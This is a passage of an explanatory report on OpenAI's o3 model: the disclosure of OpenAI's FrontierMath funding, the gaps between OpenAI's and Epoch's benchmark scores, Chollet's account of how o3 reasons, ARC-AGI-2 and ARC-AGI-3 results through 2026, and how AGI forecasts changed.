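Knowing about OpenAI's funding could have changed contributors' decisions. Some may have thought they were helping to build an early warning of dangerous progress, and would not have wanted to give an AI company a tool for speeding it up. Others might have accepted less money from a nonprofit than they would have asked of OpenAI. Epoch had a good reason to take the funding, because a benchmark of this size was expensive and OpenAI's money made it possible. But that does not explain why Epoch failed to tell every contributor that an AI company was paying.

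### Epoch's test of released o3

Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after the model went on sale. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the released o3 scored about 10%, while o4-mini, a smaller model OpenAI launched alongside it, scored between 15% and 19%.

The differences between o3-preview and the released o3 could account for some of the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives other possible reasons. OpenAI might have used better scaffolding or more test-time compute, and its score might come from a November 2024 set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's runs, so it could not say which of these mattered.

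Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 25% and 10%, which is about four standard errors for sets of 180 and 290 problems. The change in the problem set probably cannot explain all of it either. Released o3 answered about 29 of the 290 problems correctly. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, it would have scored only 16% on that set.

However, Epoch's result is close to the lower of OpenAI's two December scores. The released o3 may have performed about as well as o3-preview did with ordinary amounts of compute.

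The test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 25.2% figure, because it used a different model under different conditions. To check the figure, Epoch would have needed to run o3-preview itself, with OpenAI's scaffolding and compute, on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. The low score does not show that OpenAI misreported its result, but it does show that customers could not expect 25% from the o3 they could buy.

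OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3-mini showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported that the model, at its high reasoning setting and prompted to use a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt. Epoch measured 11%. Their results also differed by difficulty. OpenAI reported a score of over 28% on Tier 3, only slightly below the overall figure, while Epoch found that the model at its medium setting did much better on Tier 1 than on the harder tiers.

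Glazer had the chains of thought from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run. They were extremely long, and the model did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors and backtracking until it found a solution it was confident in. This suggests that extra test-time compute explains a good part of the o3-mini gap, and makes the same explanation more plausible for o3. Glazer was fairly sure the public could not get that level of performance from the model.

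### FrontierMath after o3

It took most of 2025 for a model to pass 25.2% in Epoch's own tests. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported that the best single run Epoch had seen by October on the private problems of Tiers 1–3 was 29%. Scores then rose much faster. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, and in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% there and 88% on Tier 4, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported. OpenAI is the only AI company with access to the private problems, so Claude Fable 5's results show that a model does not need such access to do well.

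Claude Fable 5's scores come from a corrected version of the test. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. On 12 June Epoch released the new version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

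Epoch worded one of the public problems incorrectly, and several models gave the right answer to the question as written. Such mistakes usually lower a model's score, so o3's December score may understate how many problems it could solve. They can also help detect memorisation, because a model that reproduces a wrong answer from the key has probably seen the key.

Epoch changed its policy in June 2025, committing to keep ownership of new benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access to them, tell all contributors who is paying and name the funders at release. The change did not undo the FrontierMath contract, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of that benchmark.

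Epoch has since turned to unsolved problems, which have no solutions to leak. In January 2026 it launched a collection of open problems with programs that check proposed answers. Epoch sells access to these programs on uniform, non-exclusive terms, according to its *FrontierMath*. In September it added 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. That month OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the record on Epoch's combined index of mathematics benchmarks.

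## Chollet's reading of o3 and the argument over AGI timelines

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 as a first attempt to measure intelligence, which he defined as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently and solve unfamiliar problems. He later argued that language models could not adapt to problems unlike those in their training data. In *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he attributed much of their apparent progress on weak points to brittle fixes by human annotators. In early December 2024 the test was five years old and still unbeaten, and *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) called it the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world. Two weeks later o3-preview passed the 85% mark. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and offered a theory of how o3 had done it, but said o3 was not AGI.

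### A store of small programs

In ARC Prize's announcement, Chollet theorized that an ordinary language model learns millions of small programs from human writing during training. By programs he meant learned procedures, such as a way of putting a sentence into the past tense. In his account, when prompted, the model fetches the program that fits and applies it. With enough training data, it can become very good at any given task, but it has nothing to fetch when a task is new. Chollet took GPT-4o's 5% score on ARC-AGI-1 as evidence, since simple software that tried huge numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier.

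A new task requires the solver to combine known procedures into a new program. Suppose a puzzle's rule is to extend each coloured square downwards until it hits an obstacle, and then to change its colour. A model may know how to extend a line, detect an obstacle and recolour a square without having seen the three combined. Chollet thought that earlier language models had more than enough of these procedures but could not recombine them, and that OpenAI's o-series models could.

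In Chollet's account, the chain of thought is the new program, which the model writes in English and carries out as it goes. He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought while a second model evaluates which ones look promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which explores possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. He said his description of the search was speculation.

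Chollet also expected two weaknesses. A computer can run ordinary code on a puzzle's examples and check whether it produces the right grids, but only a language model can carry out and judge instructions in English, and its judgement might fail on unfamiliar problems. This weakness is milder on ARC puzzles, because the model can apply its rule to the example inputs and compare the results with the given outputs. His other concern was that o3 relied on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero had taught itself by playing.

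### What OpenAI said about how o3 works

OpenAI described o3 more simply. Nat McAleese, a researcher at the company, wrote that o3 "is powered by further scaling up RL [reinforcement learning] beyond o1". A model trained this way can learn to check its work and backtrack within one chain of thought, so it needs no separate search program or evaluator.

o3-preview's token counts on the semi-private set fit this description, since the high-compute setting made more attempts, not longer ones, and a vote could pick the answer without an evaluator. In April 2025 ARC Prize still called its own ideas about the released o3 speculative.

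The quality of o3-preview's attempts had clearly improved. In September 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had argued that more test-time compute alone would not produce AGI. It estimated that beating ARC-AGI just by generating more candidate programs would take over 100 million programs. o3-preview beat it with 1,024 attempts per task, although each attempt was long.

Some readers felt, with some justification, that Chollet was protecting his old position by treating o3 as a different kind of system. He wrote that o3's improvement over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything", but if o3 is a language model with more reinforcement learning, the design of the network may not have changed. His earlier, narrower claim that training bigger models on more text would not be enough holds up better, because o3 got its score through a different kind of training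 and far more computation per answer.

### R1-Zero and human-written reasoning

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, which provided a test of Chollet's point about human data. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on worked examples of reasoning, a step called supervised fine-tuning, but trained R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning.

ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reported scores on the semi-private set of 14% for R1-Zero and 15.8% for R1. With 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points, so the difference is too small to show that either model was better. R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per task, compared with about 6,000 for R1. On the AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported 71% for R1-Zero and 76% for R1, up from about 40% for the model both started from.

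ARC Prize concluded that a model can learn to reason without expert examples in subjects where a computer can check the answers, but thought that such examples were still necessary for reasoning across a wider range of subjects. DeepSeek had noted that R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages, though ARC Prize saw little sign of this on its puzzles.

This counts against Chollet's claim that such systems cannot acquire the ability on their own, at least for mathematics, code and puzzles. It does not establish how OpenAI trained o1 and o3, because ARC Prize was only guessing that OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero also scored far below o3-preview, and it started from a model that had been trained on a great deal of human reasoning in ordinary text. ARC Prize still expected that a scaled-up R1-Zero could beat ARC-AGI-1 without expert examples.

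### From 3% to 96% on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet said that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles, including about 9% of the public evaluation set at the high-compute setting. He also cited early tests suggesting that o3 might score under 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2, even with high compute, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%.

ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, uses the same coloured grids, but its rules have more interacting parts. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*, Chollet later compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, and said the test measures whether a system can combine known concepts in new ways.

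The released o3 scored 1.9% at its low setting and 2.9% at medium, or about two to four of the 120 tasks. Chollet's forecast was right by a wide margin, although he made it about o3-preview, which used much more compute.

The part of his forecast about people is harder to confirm. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that between two and ten people tried each task, and that at least two untrained members of the public solved it. This shows that every task can be solved without special knowledge. But a task that eight out of ten people failed would still have qualified, so the result does not show that a typical person, or even a smart one, would score 95%.

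AI systems closed the gap in about a year and a half. The scores below come from the analysis of released o3, from ARC Prize's *Results*, and, for GPT-5.5, from ddxgz (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium setting | 2.9% | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% |
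| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

Some of the ARC-AGI-2 gain may come from practice with the format. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. ARC Prize concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training data and that this was probably helping, though it could not measure how much.

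Small independent teams have also beaten the test. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, in a competition where systems run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The best score a year earlier was 24%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games. Players get no rules or stated goal and have to discover both by acting. Scores depend partly on how many actions a system uses compared with people, because a player that understands a game quickly wastes fewer moves. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it.

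ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

The scores depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses features of the developer's own system to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the other. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2%.

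ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. But human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the second setup is arguably fairer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Chollet accepted such general-purpose settings as long as they were available to all customers and the developer had not built them for the test.

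### When the easy tasks run out

In the o3 announcement, Chollet also wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible". ARC Prize (2025) made this idea its programme in January, promising new tests that would shrink this gap towards zero.

An advantage of the criterion is that it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. A single task that is easy for people but that no AI system can do is enough to show that AGI has not arrived. Proving that it has arrived is harder, because such a task may exist even if no one has thought of it. Chollet's wording also leaves open which tasks count. Folding laundry is easy for people, for example, but ARC-AGI tests only what a system can do through a computer.

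ARC Prize judged in January 2026 that AI had not met the criterion, and in mid-2026 ARC Prize (2026) could still describe ARC-AGI-3 as easy for people and hard for AI. By September that was no longer true. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a system passed 85%, ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 15 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. Tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI are evidently becoming harder to make, though AI companies also give ARC-AGI much more attention than they did before o3.

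ARC Prize did not claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person can. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. Many people may find that hard too. If they do, a low score would show a real limit of AI but would not be evidence against AGI under Chollet's 2024 criterion, which concerns tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

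### Did o3 change AGI forecasts?

People who thought o3 brought AGI closer pointed to how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-1 had risen, from 5% to 87.5% within a year. They expected the method to keep working, because OpenAI could increase both reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and they expected the cost to fall. Sceptics replied that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so success in mathematics and code might not carry over to other work. They added that o3-preview cost far more than a person and had trained on ARC puzzles.

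OpenAI's leaders were confident about AGI before and after the o3 preview. At a New York Times event on 4 December 2024, Sam Altman said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and matter much less. In his January 2025 essay "Reflections", he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" as it had traditionally understood it, and that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Later in January, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and asked his followers to lower their expectations a hundredfold. He already knew about o3 on 4 December, so these statements cannot show whether o3 changed his mind. He also had a commercial interest in optimism.

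Reactions in online forums varied. One commenter who had found Chollet's arguments convincing called the ARC score "a huge update" and now thought it much less plausible that AGI was a century away. Another kept a forecast in the 2030s because o3 did not solve long projects or permanent memory. A third became less excited on learning that o3 had written the equivalent of 43 million words per puzzle. A fourth did not change their forecast, because they had already allowed for such a model after rumours about OpenAI's research. Another argument was that o3 would lead investors to fund training systems costing $100 billion or more, which would bring AGI forward by a few years in scenarios where progress would otherwise have stalled.

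The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 experts for a report published in March 2025, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It is unclear from the question whether a reasoning model such as o3 counts as a current approach.

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected benchmark predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, so that they could compare forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement. The later forecasts were generally higher. On FrontierMath, o3's reported score exceeded the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025.

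Some of that rise was almost automatic, since anyone answering after 20 December knew the new record. Later respondents may also have differed from earlier ones. And someone who forecasts a higher benchmark score does not necessarily expect AGI sooner.

These forecasters were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecast of 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, with an actual result of 1.13. They overestimated progress on the software test SWE-bench Verified, forecasting 88% when the best score was 80.9%.

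In early 2025, the median forecast for AGI's arrival on the forecasting site Metaculus was mid-2030, with the middle half of forecasts running from 2026 to 2039, according to Longterm Wiki. This is a single reading from after the o3 announcement, so it does not show whether o3 changed the forecasts.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) follows Metaculus and several named forecasters over a longer period. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later during 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026, so any push from o3 towards earlier dates did not last through 2025. The chart rounds all forecasts to four dates and mixes different definitions of AGI, so it cannot show what happened in the weeks around 20 December. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, slightly shortened its timelines again (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026).

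Chollet now expects AGI fairly soon. He discussed the question "AGI by 2030?" in an interview with the podcast Lightcone (2026) on 27 March. According to a machine-written summary by Summify, apparently of the same conversation, he predicted AGI by 2030, around the time of a sixth or seventh ARC-AGI test. He still favoured program synthesis over current deep learning as the more efficient way to reach AGI.

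### How the arguments have fared

The optimists were right about the speed of progress and the method. Reasoning models kept improving after o3, and ARC Prize, long a critic of scaling, compared the invention of long chains of thought to that of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The objection about cost has weakened the most. By 2026 a model could match o3-preview's best ARC-AGI-1 score at a cost thousands of times lower, and Chollet himself had told readers in December 2024 to plan for such a drop.

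The objection about training on the test was stronger. The released version of o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder test in the same format, which showed that a high ARC-AGI-1 score implied little about performance on new puzzles. Later models have succeeded on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, which weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a developer can still train its model on thousands of similar puzzles.

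The claim that the method works only on checkable tasks has proved partly right. AI has advanced fastest where answers can be checked, but its achievements there have not been small. ARC Prize argued in January 2026 that AI could reliably automate a task if the model's training covered the subject and something could verify the result. Mathematics meets both conditions, and AI has gone much further there than most sceptics expected. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. ARC Prize's organisers saw such results as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally.

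Progress was also uneven. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the longstanding cycle double cover conjecture, did badly at simple puzzle games. The test setup was part of the cause, and GPT-6 mastered the games within weeks. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's mathematical ability was a poor guide to what else it could do.

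Most forecasters still put AGI decades away in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a demanding definition, which required a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median year for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was 2047.

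Those years leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that chance included, the median expert's views together imply even odds of AGI only by the late 2050s. This is much later than Chollet's 2030, but the definitions also differ. A system could meet ARC Prize's standard of learning new skills as efficiently as a person before it beat leading professionals in every office job.

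The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before GPT-6 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At least one of its short-term forecasts was already looking too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.
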